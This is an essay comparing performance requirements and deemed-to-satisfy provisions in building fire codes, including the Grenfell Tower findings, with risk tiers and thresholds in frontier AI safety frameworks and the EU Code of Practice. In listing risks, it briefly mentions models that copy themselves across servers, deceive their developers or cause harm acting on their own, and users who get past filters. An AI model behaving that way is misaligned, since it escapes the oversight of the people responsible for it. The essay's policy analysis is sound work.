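# Performance requirements and deemed-to-satisfy solutions in frontier AI safety standards

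## How performance-based building codes and AI safety frameworks work

A performance-based building code sets the results that a building must achieve and lets the designer choose how to achieve them. Most such codes also include specifications of materials, dimensions and layouts that count as achieving the result. A designer may use a different solution after showing that it meets the same requirement. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom all regulate construction in this way. Rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are much newer. Companies wrote the first ones in 2023, and legislators in the European Union and several American states have since followed.

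Flames from a burning flat can climb the outside wall of a ten-storey apartment block and enter the storeys above, so a designer in Sydney has to choose a wall that prevents this. One way is to follow the tables in the Australian Building Codes Board's *NCC 2022 Volume One*, part of the National Construction Code. One table puts apartment buildings of three or more storeys in Type A, the most fire-resistant of three types of construction, and another requires external walls in Type A buildings to be non-combustible. The board also lists materials that count as non-combustible, so a designer who picks one of them doesn't need a test to show that it is safe enough.

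The other way is to prove that a different wall meets the requirement. Suppose the architect wants cladding with a combustible layer. Under a procedure elsewhere in *NCC 2022 Volume One*, a laboratory tests the complete wall system to the Australian standard AS 5113, including any cavity and the barriers that close it off at each floor. The designer shows by calculation that fire will not spread to neighbouring buildings, and specifies sprinklers throughout the building, including the balconies. If the building is over 25 metres high, the sprinkler system also needs enough water to serve two storeys at once and a valve on every floor, so that one storey can be shut off without shutting off the rest.

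### The layers of the code

The board arranges its rules in layers, starting with the objective, which states their purpose. The fire objective has five parts, including safeguarding people from injury, helping fire crews do their work and keeping fire from spreading between buildings. Below the objective, functional statements describe in general terms how a building serves it, for instance by holding back fire long enough for the occupants to leave. According to the board's commentary, a building may burn and even collapse and still comply, provided that it meets the code's criteria and endangers neither life nor other property.

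A performance requirement is a mandatory rule that states an outcome and leaves the means open. The one that applies to the Sydney wall, clause C1P2, requires a building to have elements that, "to the degree necessary", avoid the spread of fire to exits, to flats and public corridors, between buildings and within the building. The necessary degree depends on eleven listed matters, such as the number of storeys, the fire load (roughly, how much there is to burn), the distance to other property and the time people need to get out. C1P2 does not mention non-combustible materials, which appear only in the deemed-to-satisfy solutions.

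The same sentence of building law can require very different levels of fire protection, and the approving authority decides how much is enough for each building. The Australian Building Codes Board gives two examples. A single-storey poultry shed may need no protection against the spread of fire, because it stands far from its neighbours and the few people who work there know it well and can walk straight out. A city office tower on the street line, close to other towers, may need a great deal.

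A deemed-to-satisfy provision is a published set of instructions that a builder can follow to be treated as meeting a performance requirement, though the legal weight of doing so varies by country. The Australian Building Codes Board, in *Part A2 Compliance with the NCC*, likens these provisions to a recipe book because they prescribe what goes where and how. They are optional, since the performance requirements are the only technical provisions in the code that a building has to meet. Some performance requirements have no deemed-to-satisfy provision, so the designer must prove that the design meets them.

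An alternative solution is a design that departs from the deemed-to-satisfy provisions and is backed by evidence that it meets the performance requirement. The current Australian code calls it a Performance Solution. One building can combine the two approaches, with ordinary walls that follow the provisions and an unusual staircase justified by evidence. The designer first identifies every performance requirement the departure affects, including those in other parts of the code, because a change to a staircase may affect smoke or structure as well as escape. The next steps are a written brief agreed as far as possible with the people concerned, the analysis, a comparison of the results with the brief's acceptance criteria, and a final report that records any conditions on which the solution depends.

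A verification method is a test, calculation or inspection that shows whether a design meets the requirement. One calculation, for example, covers the spread of fire between neighbouring plots. A burning building must not expose the boundary to more than 80 kilowatts of heat per square metre, and the limit falls to 40 at one metre beyond the boundary, 20 at three metres and 10 at six. A building on the boundary must also withstand 80 kilowatts per square metre without igniting, and one set six metres back must withstand 10. Where nobody can test or calculate, the Australian Building Codes Board, in *How it works*, accepts the judgement of a qualified expert. It also accepts documentary evidence about a product, and a comparison showing that the design performs at least as well as the deemed-to-satisfy solution.

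That last method is especially important because the code lacks numerical safety targets. The board acknowledges "the absence of specific safety targets", and no clause gives an acceptable number of deaths or fires per year. Its general method for fire engineering therefore requires a design to be at least as safe as the relevant recipe. The recipes grew out of older state and territory regulations, and the board treats them as a fair record of what society expects. Much of the code's safety level therefore comes from the prescriptive codes that preceded it, which makes its structure harder to copy in a field without such codes.

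Victoria's Building and Plumbing Commission explains that the newest edition, the 2025 code, requires a structural Performance Solution to be equivalent to the deemed-to-satisfy provisions, whereas the 2022 code also allowed a designer to show directly that it met the performance requirements. PlanSA's *National updates* records that the board released the 2025 code on 1 May 2026. Each state chooses when to adopt it. New South Wales will do so in May 2027, according to the NSW Government's *NSW to adopt new National Construction Code in May 2027*, so the 2022 code still governs the wall in Sydney.

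### Why countries adopted this structure, and the fire at Grenfell Tower

Rules about outcomes date back at least to the Code of Hammurabi, which required the builder of a house to make its walls solid (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003). *Performance-Based Regulation*, the article that cites this example, reports on a workshop where American regulators and researchers gave two main reasons for preferring outcomes to instructions. Firms can look for the cheapest way to reach the required level, and the rule can still apply when new technology makes a list of approved techniques outdated. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) describes the same motive across many industries, where governments came to think that detailed instructions held back efficiency and innovation.

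Workshop participants also raised objections. Finding a way to comply costs money, and some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told what to do. Outcomes can also be hard to measure, especially when the regulator has to rely on a prediction. A building code that keeps its deemed-to-satisfy solutions and also allows other ways to comply addresses the first objection, because small builders can keep following instructions. It doesn't address the second, because someone still has to judge whether an unusual wall would hold back a fire.

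English building law contains a requirement much like Australia's. The external walls of a building "shall adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", as quoted in HSE's *External walls, balconies, and ban on combustible materials*. On 14 June 2017, a fire that began in one flat spread over the whole of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey residential block in London, and killed 72 people. The government set up the Grenfell Tower Inquiry under a retired judge, Sir Martin Moore-Bick. The inquiry published its account of the night on 30 October 2019 and found that the cladding was the "principal" reason the fire spread so rapidly, according to ARCH's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report published* (2024).

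The final report, on the underlying causes, followed on 4 September 2024, after more than 300 days of evidence. 5 Essex Chambers' *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report published* quotes the report's central conclusion that the fire was the culmination of "decades of failure" by central government and the construction industry to look into the danger of combustible materials in the walls of high-rise homes, and to act on what they knew. Fortune's *London's Grenfell inferno was 'culmination of decades of failure'* (2024) reports that the inquiry also found "systematic dishonesty" among firms that made building materials, and that Moore-Bick called all the deaths avoidable. The deaths occurred even though the building code stated the required outcome soundly.

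### Frontier AI and its safety frameworks

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions written line by line. It is usually a neural network, which consists of millions or billions of simple units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the numbers that control how the units respond, called parameters or weights, until the outputs fit the training data. Anyone who copies the parameters has a copy of the model. Some models do one job, such as finding tumours in scans. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can write, program, do research and increasingly act on a user's behalf. Frontier AI means general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. This is close to the definition in *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024).

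AI safety frameworks focus on large-scale harms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the research organisation METR, compares documents from twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The documents most often cover AI that helps with biological weapons, helps with cyberattacks, or automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. Some companies also consider models that copy themselves across servers, manipulate people on a large scale or deceive their developers.

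The documents METR covers are safety frameworks, in which a developer states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and how it decides on release. A safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as filtering its outputs or encrypting its parameters. All twelve companies described measures to prevent misuse of a released model, and eleven described measures against theft of the parameters.

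A capability tier is a defined level of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR studied had two. In biology and chemistry, a model reached the "High" tier if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reached the "Critical" tier if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle for a biological threat without human involvement. The framework called for safeguards before release at the High tier, and during development as well at the Critical tier, whatever the company's release plans. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also calls for signatories to define tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

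A tier works roughly like the number of storeys in a block of flats, in that both sort cases by danger and attach stricter requirements to the more dangerous ones. But the building code gives the designer of a Type A building a specification for the wall, whereas OpenAI's High tier set a performance requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying how to do so. Assigning a tier is also harder than counting storeys, because it requires elicitation, the effort made in a test to bring out everything the model can do. Only seven of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment to elicitation. The greatest difference is that the company that must meet the AI requirement also wrote it.

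### Three types of regulation

Over two decades, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his colleagues have classified rules by what they require of a firm, and their categories help classify both building codes and AI safety frameworks. Prescriptive regulation requires or prohibits specific actions. In building codes, an example is the requirement that a wall be non-combustible. For AI, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites the EU AI Act's ban on scraping images for facial recognition tools. The regulator has to know the right action in advance, but can usually tell whether the firm has taken it.

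Performance-based regulation sets a required result, as clause C1P2 does for fire. Coglianese and Crum give a modest AI example, a car braking system that uses AI and can reasonably face the same test as any other braking system. Such rules may be loose or tight. Coglianese and Nash contrast an order to keep plants beside a railway from becoming a fire hazard with an order to keep them three feet from the track. The first, looser order leaves more to the judgement of both the railway and the inspector. C1P2 is also a loose rule, while the heat limits at the boundary are a tight one. Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform performance tests will suit general-purpose models, because their uses are too many and varied for an outsider to specify.

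Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks and to write and follow a plan for managing them. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* draws its cases from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, where plants differ too much for one set of instructions to suit most of them. Building codes use this approach sparingly. The nearest Australian example is the design brief that a fire engineer must prepare under the code's general fire safety method. The engineer must involve the client, the architect, the fire service and others, record any dissent, and consider whether an independent engineer should review the work. The brief must also set out how people will evacuate and how managers must run the building.

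This type of rule is far more prominent in AI. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The provision, as METR quotes it, does not set a level of safety that the framework must reach.

Coglianese and Crum think this should be the main way to regulate AI, because the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. There is some evidence for their view from other fields, where mandatory planning preceded falls in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. But they would not rely on planning alone. Where a danger is well understood, a regulator could prescribe the response, for example by requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when someone asks it for self-harm instructions.

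Schuett and colleagues reach a similar starting point but put more weight on what comes later. They would begin with broad principles under close oversight, because the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new and regulators lack expertise. They expect the rules to become more specific as that changes. Specific rules would give developers certainty and make enforcement easier, but they would also go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues differ from Coglianese and Crum mostly in emphasis, and a layered code can accommodate both views. Its requirement can stay broad while recipes are added for matters that engineers have come to understand, and nobody has to wait for a complete set.

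It is less clear whether AI safety has any problems stable enough for a deemed-to-satisfy solution yet. A wall that passed its test last year hasn't changed since, but a filter that worked on last year's model may now have to work on a more capable one.

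## Setting the performance requirement

Someone must decide what a wall or a filter has to achieve before anyone can approve it in advance. In England, requirement B4(1) of the Building Regulations 2010 requires external walls to "adequately resist" fire, including its spread from one building to another, and the designer must take into account the building's height, use and position. The requirement is binding law because ministers made the regulations under an Act of Parliament, but the regulations do not define "adequately".

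Suppose flames break out of a third-floor window in a ten-storey block. An adequate wall might be one that keeps them from ever reaching the fourth floor, or one that delays them for half an hour while people leave. The designer also has to choose which fire to plan for, since a burning sofa behind the window and a burning van at the foot of the wall heat the cladding very differently. Other open questions are how often a wall of this type may fail, and how much evidence is needed to show that it won't fail more often than that. Two competent engineers could read the same requirement for an adequate wall and answer these questions differently.

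The Australian wording is deliberately just as open. Clause C1P1, the companion to the fire-spread clause C1P2, requires a building to have elements that "to the degree necessary" stay structurally stable during a fire. In its commentary, the Australian Building Codes Board explains that the approving authority may decide that a particular item or level of performance is unnecessary. The clause does not mention fire-resistance levels, which rate how long an element lasts in a standard fire test, so a designer may try to show that a column does not need a fire-resistance rating because the building has sprinklers.

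This flexibility lets one requirement cover both a poultry shed and an office tower, but it also lets the engineers who have to comply make part of a public decision. *Improving fire safety Performance Solutions* (2024), a consultation paper from the Australian Building Codes Board, acknowledges that where a requirement has no clear target, practitioners "can, to some extent, determine the acceptable policy level". An engineer whose client wants a cheaper wall then partly decides how much danger the residents should accept.

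### Putting numbers into building requirements

One remedy is to write numbers into the requirement itself, as the Australian Building Codes Board's *NCC 2022 Volume Two* (2022) does for houses. A house within 900 millimetres of the boundary must withstand 92.6 kilowatts of heat per square metre for 60 minutes, with a probability of failure no greater than 0.01. Automatic smoke warnings must have an efficacy and a reliability each greater than 0.95. South Australia replaced the heat clause with one that has no number and requires only that a house be "protected from the spread of fire".

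Other parts of the 2022 code contain similar figures. In bushfire areas, the Australian Building Codes Board requires designers to plan for a fire so severe that a worse one comes, on average, no more than once in 100 years, or once in 200 years for public buildings such as hospitals. The Board's summary of the fire changes also lists new figures for the flow and pressure of firefighting water.

All these numbers describe a component or the event it must survive, not how likely people in the building are to die in a fire. To limit the risk to people directly, a code needs two measures. Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given person comes to harm. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single event harms at least a stated number of people. A theatre may be safe enough for each visitor, who spends a few hours a year there, and still have an unacceptable chance of a fire that kills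 hundreds.

The public draft of the 2022 code had limits for both. In its proposed Part A8, the Australian Building Codes Board gave "to the degree necessary" a numerical meaning, based on the yearly risk that occupants meet untenable conditions (roughly, smoke or heat too severe for them to get out safely). In homes and care buildings, an individual risk below 1 in 200,000 a year would pass and one above 1 in 2,000 would fail. For offices, shops and most other buildings, the limits were 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The societal limits became stricter as the number of people rose:

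| People exposed in one fire | Passes at or below (per year) | Fails above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3.1 million | 1 in 31,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 3.1 billion | 1 in 31 million |

These figures fit a formula in which the lower limit is 10⁻⁵ ÷ N^1.5, where N is the number of people exposed, and the upper limit is a hundred times that. A fire that exposes ten times as many people must therefore be about 32 times rarer. This makes one fire that exposes 1,000 people count as worse than 100 fires that expose ten each, whereas they would count the same if the limits fell only in proportion to N.

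A design between the two limits would pass if it was no riskier than a similar building that followed the deemed-to-satisfy provisions. Designers who relied on that comparison from the start could ignore the numbers.

The draft was more direct about the apartment wall in Sydney, setting numerical limits on the probability of failure. Once a reportable fire had started, the probability that it would spread from one storey to the next could not exceed 1 in 100. The limit was 1 in 1,000 for the façade failing to withstand flames from a window, a fire on a balcony or a burning vehicle beside it. The draft would have settled which limits applied, though engineers could still have disagreed over whether a wall met them.

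The Australian Building Codes Board left Part A8 out of the final code. In a seminar on the 2022 edition, a speaker for the board said it was still committed to quantification. Two years later, though, the board proposed no change to the fire requirements in the next edition and planned only an optional framework for quantifying them in its engineering guidance. It also proposed to stop designers from justifying a fire safety solution by expert judgement alone, so that practitioners could not set levels of public safety "solely at their own discretion".

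In *National Construction Code 2025 Volume 1*, Ho (2026) told builders and designers in Victoria that the 2025 code sets minimum reliability indices for structural components. These minimums vary with the importance of the building and the type of load. Designers may use the older approach for 12 months after the code is adopted. In its basic form, a reliability index is the average difference between a component's strength and the load on it, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. If the difference follows a bell curve, an index of 3 means a failure probability of about 1 in 740, and an index of 4 means about 1 in 32,000. Engineers can calculate these figures because they have long records of wind speeds and can test as many beams to breaking point as they need.

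Even this requirement won't bind engineers everywhere. The Association of Consulting Architects' *National Construction Code update* reports that one jurisdiction has ruled out adopting the 2025 edition of the code.

### Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to such models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. Its nearest equivalent to a performance requirement is Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which requires a company to describe and justify how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, the company may develop, market or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and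 repeat the assessment.

For each risk, the company defines tiers of capability, which must be measurable. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk itself. Where tiers don't suit a risk, the company can use other acceptance criteria, except for the four risks the Code specifies: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. It must also explain why its use of the tiers keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

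"Measurable" is stricter than "adequately", but it applies to the tier, not the outcome. A company can measure whether a model answers 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly. The result helps to place the model in a tier, but it does not show how much danger remains once the safeguards are working. Measure 3.4 does require an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, but the estimate may be either a range of percentages or a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", and the Code sets no upper limit on it.

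The company must also apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that missed some of its capabilities, and for people who bypass or disable the safeguards. The European Commission lets the company decide how large the margin should be. Before release, the company must report the details of the margin to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

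Measure 4.1 is therefore as open as C1P2, but the company, rather than an approving authority, makes the first decision about what is acceptable and sends its reasons to the regulator.

### Outcome wording in company frameworks

The companies' own documents fill that gap mostly with qualitative terms. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It is much less precise about how likely such harm may be, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this standard "super vague" and found it unclear what level of assurance would suffice. The wording still matters because a May 2026 document relating OpenAI's practices to Californian and EU law describes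 the framework as the foundation of the company's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to the language of risk. In version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the first tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives to people with low or medium resources adds "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths is ten expected deaths. Somebody could in principle set a limit in those terms, but the tier's definition does not contain one.

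The comparison is with a world without generative AI, but other companies chose different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival's model already gives the same help, a new model can still reach OpenAI's tier but may fall short of Meta's. When several companies release similar models within months of each other, Meta's wording could allow each of them to conclude that its own model adds little.

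Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to "keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level", and the company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February and described the policy as voluntary. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review, with notes on the old safety levels in an appendix. A risk report can show how a company reached its view of a model, but a reader who wants to dispute that view still needs some idea of how much risk is too much.

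xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, put more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most other companies in METR's comparison. Microsoft defends qualitative tiers because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing. Even an exact benchmark score measures only what a model can do, so a standard would still need to define the tolerable level of harm separately.

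In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds for frontier AI, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommend combining risk thresholds with capability tiers. A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much, for instance by capping the increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a given amount of damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability tiers but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to work out where the capability tiers belong, then rely mainly on the tiers to make decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the thresholds. The Australian rules for houses divide the work similarly. The code board has decided how much risk of fire spread is tolerable, and the builder only has to meet requirements stated in heat and minutes.

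### A worked risk sum

An invented case shows what happens when a regulator applies a risk threshold directly. The catastrophe is an event that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without the model. Its probability must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year for each model, which is the same as 10 in 100,000. The developer identifies three pathways and estimates each one, perhaps as part of a safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use):

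- Thieves copy the model's parameters and remove its safeguards: 3 in 100,000 a year.
- The model causes the disaster while acting on its own: 4 in 100,000.
- A customer gets past the filters and uses the public service to prepare an attack: 5 in 100,000.

The total is 12 in 100,000, so the model fails. Simple addition is accurate enough here because two such disasters in the same year would be extremely unlikely. If the pathways are independent, the exact figure is 11.9995 in 100,000.

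The developer then introduces identity checks that halve the largest risk, from 5 to 2.5. The new total is 3 + 4 + 2.5 = 9.5 in 100,000, and the model passes. Cutting the risk from theft from 3 to 0.5 would have produced the same total. The regulator would accept either change, and this freedom to choose is the main attraction of a performance requirement.

If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and all are wrong in the same direction, the true total could be anywhere from 0.95 to 95 in 100,000. That ranges from about a tenth of the limit to more than nine times it. The earlier failing result was just as uncertain, because the true total could have been 1.2 rather than 12. Errors in the same direction are quite plausible, since all three estimates may rest on one assumption, such as that testers had found everything the model could do.

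To be sure of the result despite a tenfold error, a regulator would need a safety margin of ten and would accept only estimates of 1 in 100,000 or less. The developer would then have to bring its total down from 12 to 1, which is far harder than reaching 9.5. A less strict option would be to use two limits, as the Australian draft does. Estimates below 1 in 100,000 would pass, those above 100 in 100,000 would fail, and anything in between would go to a comparison. Both versions of the model would fall in between. The comparison would need a model whose risk people already accept, and nobody has agreed on one for AI.

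An AI regulator would also have to decide whether to limit the risk from each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten developers each released a model with a risk of 9.5 in 100,000 a year, every model would pass, but the combined risk would be almost 1 in 1,000 a year. The Australian draft set its limits per building. For a fire that exposed 1,000 people, even the upper limit was about 3,000 times stricter than the limit in this example, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because there are far more buildings than frontier models.

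### The lack of loss statistics and accepted physics

Fire engineers can estimate the inputs to such a calculation. Fires are common enough to count, and engineers can calculate how much heat reaches a wall from a fire of a given size and distance, then check the result in a laboratory. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a good record so far would prove little. If the yearly probability of a disaster is p, the chance of seeing none in n years of operation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 in 10,000, a regulator would need about 30,000 disaster-free years, added up across all models. There is also no accepted equation for converting a score on a biology test into a number of attacks, and people who intend harm adapt to safeguards.

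A recital in the EU Code acknowledges part of this problem by giving the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment of a risk. The principle supports caution but does not provide the missing risk estimate.

Fire codes, however, also began with unquantified outcomes, and a requirement can evidently be binding and useful for decades without a number in it. Australia's code has been performance-based since 1996, and its general fire clauses for large buildings still contain no limit on deaths or injuries. The board drafted such limits with far better data than any AI regulator has, but then held them back.

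Australian engineers who can't say what "the degree necessary" means can follow the deemed-to-satisfy provisions instead, but a developer who writes "acceptable" into a safety framework has no such provisions, so the comparison is less reassuring than it appears.

The smoke alarm requirement for houses may be a better model for AI regulators than a limit on total risk. It sets how reliable the warning must be, and applying it doesn't require predicting the number of deaths. A comparable AI rule could set what share of a fixed set of dangerous requests a filter must block, or how quickly a company must detect that someone is copying a model's parameters. Independent testers could check both. Meeting these figures would not establish the overall chance of a catastrophe, and the developer in the example could meet them while a fourth pathway that nobody had thought of stayed open. The broad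 requirement should therefore remain in force above the numerical ones, so that a developer who discovers the fourth pathway must deal with it even though no test covers it.

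## Deemed-to-satisfy provisions and their legal effect

A builder who follows a deemed-to-satisfy provision doesn't have to interpret "adequately" or "to the degree necessary", because its drafters have already translated the phrase into measurements and materials. Most of these provisions name a type of building, a component, a dimension or test rating, and the conditions under which the provision applies.

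The 2022 Australian building code has a deemed-to-satisfy provision for the load-bearing outside walls of an apartment block in Type A construction. A wall less than 1.5 metres from the side boundary needs a rating of 90/90/90. From 1.5 metres to less than three, the rating is 90/60/60, and from three metres it is 90/60/30. In a standard fire test, a 90/60/30 wall carries its load for 90 minutes, holds back flames and hot gases for 60, and limits the heat passing through it for 30. The builder measures the distance to the boundary and chooses a wall with the right rating. A council officer can check the result against the site plan and the test certificate.

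### From requirement B4(1) to a specification for insulation

England requires external walls to "adequately resist" the spread of fire, and its guidance on meeting that requirement was more complicated. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes the version that applied during the tower's refurbishment between 2012 and 2016. The Building Act 1984 allows ministers to issue practical guidance on the regulations, which they publish as Approved Documents. Approved Document B covers fire, and section 12 of its second volume covered the external walls of buildings such as blocks of flats.

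Paragraph 12.5 began with the slightly more concrete requirement that the outside of a building should not provide "a medium for fire spread" if that was likely to put health or safety at risk. Combustible cladding and large cavities might provide such a medium in tall buildings. The designer could either follow the detailed instructions in the next four paragraphs, which people in the trade called the linear route, or have a laboratory test the cladding system at full scale. The test followed British Standard BS 8414, and the results had to meet criteria published by the Building Research Establishment.

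On the linear route, paragraph 12.6 covered the outer surface of the wall and referred the designer to a diagram, under which tall buildings could use surfaces rated Class 0. Paragraph 12.7 covered what lay behind the surface. In buildings with a storey 18 metres or more above the ground, any insulation or filler material in the external walls had to be "of limited combustibility", a grade defined in an appendix. This requirement did not apply to gaskets, sealants or one kind of masonry cavity wall. Paragraph 12.8 called for barriers inside the cavities.

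A prescriptive provision spares people from interpreting the law only if they can agree on what the provision itself covers. Paragraph 12.7 was specific, but people still disagreed about its scope. The panels on Grenfell Tower had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminium. If the core was "filler material", paragraph 12.7 ruled it out. Soon after the fire, the government wrote that the core was filler material, but much of the industry had judged such panels by their surface rating under paragraph 12.6.

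### Why codes include recipes

Deemed-to-satisfy provisions save design time. The Building Safety Regulator's *Review of Approved Document B* (2026), a consultation on the English fire guidance, proposed that designers of buildings over 11 metres tall with a combustible structure, such as timber, should no longer be able to rely on the guidance alone. It estimated that the extra design time for fire-engineered schemes would cost £0.74 million over ten years. The total is small because few such buildings are built and many of their designers already do the extra work. The same requirement would cost far more if it applied to every house and shop in the country.

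Recipes also reduce the need for expertise. New Zealand calls its recipes acceptable solutions, and it also publishes a verification method for fire engineers. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *C/VM2 Verification Method* (2014) requires an engineer using it to consider ten scenarios, including a blocked exit, a smouldering fire and a fire that starts in a concealed space. One scenario calls for repeated computer modelling of a severe fire in different places. The ministry describes the method as suitable for professional fire engineers who are proficient in such modelling, and expects them to use it mostly for buildings that can't meet the acceptable solutions.

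Deemed-to-satisfy provisions help the people who check plans as much as those who draw them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry explains that an English council had five weeks to pass or reject plans, or up to two months if the applicant agreed. The council had to pass them unless they were defective or showed a breach of the law. Five weeks is enough to check whether insulation has the right rating, but not to work out from first principles how a new type of wall will behave in a fire.

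The Building Safety Regulator expects clearer guidance to bring faster approvals, fewer later repairs and better terms from insurers. Standard features also help fire crews plan for buildings they have never entered. These benefits depend on people being able to understand the guidance. Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who reviewed the English system for the government in 2018, called the Approved Documents "complex, ambiguous and not user-friendly", as quoted in the Building Safety Regulator's *Fundamental Review of Building Regulations Guidance*.

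### The level of safety in a recipe

Every deemed-to-satisfy provision has some level of safety built into it, but its drafters have rarely calculated that level. The Australian table does not show how many people would die in fires behind walls rated 90/60/60, or how many more would die if the middle figure were 45. The 18-metre line in the English guidance is just as hard to translate into a level of risk. The insulation rule did not apply to a block whose top floor was 17.9 metres up, although its residents were in practically the same danger as people in a block 20 centimetres taller.

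England's Building Safety Regulator still doesn't calculate the level of safety when it changes its guidance on how to comply. It estimated that its whole package of proposals would cost £199 million over ten years, including £12.6 million for the time designers and builders would spend learning the new text. It also estimated that the new guidance on walls would affect fewer than one in a hundred residential buildings under 11 metres, at an average cost of £1,335 each. It did not quantify the deaths and injuries the package would prevent, saying that such benefits were difficult to quantify.

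A deemed-to-satisfy provision can be sound even if nobody has calculated the level of safety it provides. Builders have followed many of these provisions for decades, and fire investigators have seen how the buildings performed. But that record applies only to buildings like the ones that produced it. If someone uses the same provision with a new material or for a much taller building, there is no calculation to show whether it still works.

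### Legal effect in four countries

The countries also differ in how far the law protects a person who follows a recipe.

| Country | Name of the recipe | Effect of following it | What a different design must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Acceptable solution | The approving authority must accept it as compliance | That it meets the performance requirements |
| Australia (2022 code) | Deemed-to-satisfy provision | The design counts as meeting the performance requirements | That it meets them, or is at least equivalent to the recipe |
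| Canada | Acceptable solution | The design complies with the code | That it performs at least as well as the recipe |
| England | Guidance in an Approved Document | Evidence of compliance, which other evidence can outweigh | That it meets the functional requirement |

The differences matter most when a deemed-to-satisfy provision is wrong. For example, guidance on doors to a staircase might mistakenly specify 30 minutes of fire resistance instead of the intended 60, and a builder might fit 30-minute doors throughout a block of flats.

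In New Zealand, section 19 of the *Building Act 2004* requires the building consent authority, usually the local council, to accept compliance with an acceptable solution as compliance with the building code. The council could not refuse the doors even if its own engineer had spotted the mistake. It could only ask the ministry to correct the document. According to Build, a New Zealand construction magazine, a builder who wanted to use a different door would have to give the council enough information to satisfy it that the building would meet the performance requirements.

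The Act gives the same protection to people who use a verification method, and such mistakes have occurred in one of these, C/VM2. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment brought the method into effect on 10 April 2012 and issued the first errata 20 days later, including corrections to the table of how long people take to set off for an exit after an alarm. A council that received a design in those 20 days would have had to accept it on the basis of the uncorrected text. Three more sets of changes followed by July 2014. When the last of them took effect, designers could keep using the previous version for another eight months, so a corrected version may coexist with the old one for a time.

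Australian builders have similar protection. The Australian Building Codes Board treats the products, building techniques and anything else its provisions specify as "deemed to meet the Performance Requirements". The builder has to follow all the appropriate provisions and use product documents or an expert's judgement to show that the doors match what the provisions describe. The builder does not have to show that a 30-minute door is good enough, so any dispute would be about whether the builder followed the provisions correctly.

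Canada's National Building Code is a model that provinces adopt with their own changes. A design complies if it follows the acceptable solutions in Division B. A design that departs from them must perform at least as well as they do in the areas covered by the objectives and functional statements attached to each one. According to the code's explanatory notes, the acceptable solutions serve as the measurable target because the objectives are entirely qualitative, and nobody could show that a design complies using the objectives alone.

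A misprint in a Canadian recipe would thus affect alternative designs as well as the doors that followed it. Someone proposing a new kind of door would have to match the misprinted 30 minutes rather than the intended 60. If a recipe were overcautious, every alternative would have to be overcautious as well. The same can happen in Australia when a designer chooses to prove equivalence with the deemed-to-satisfy provisions.

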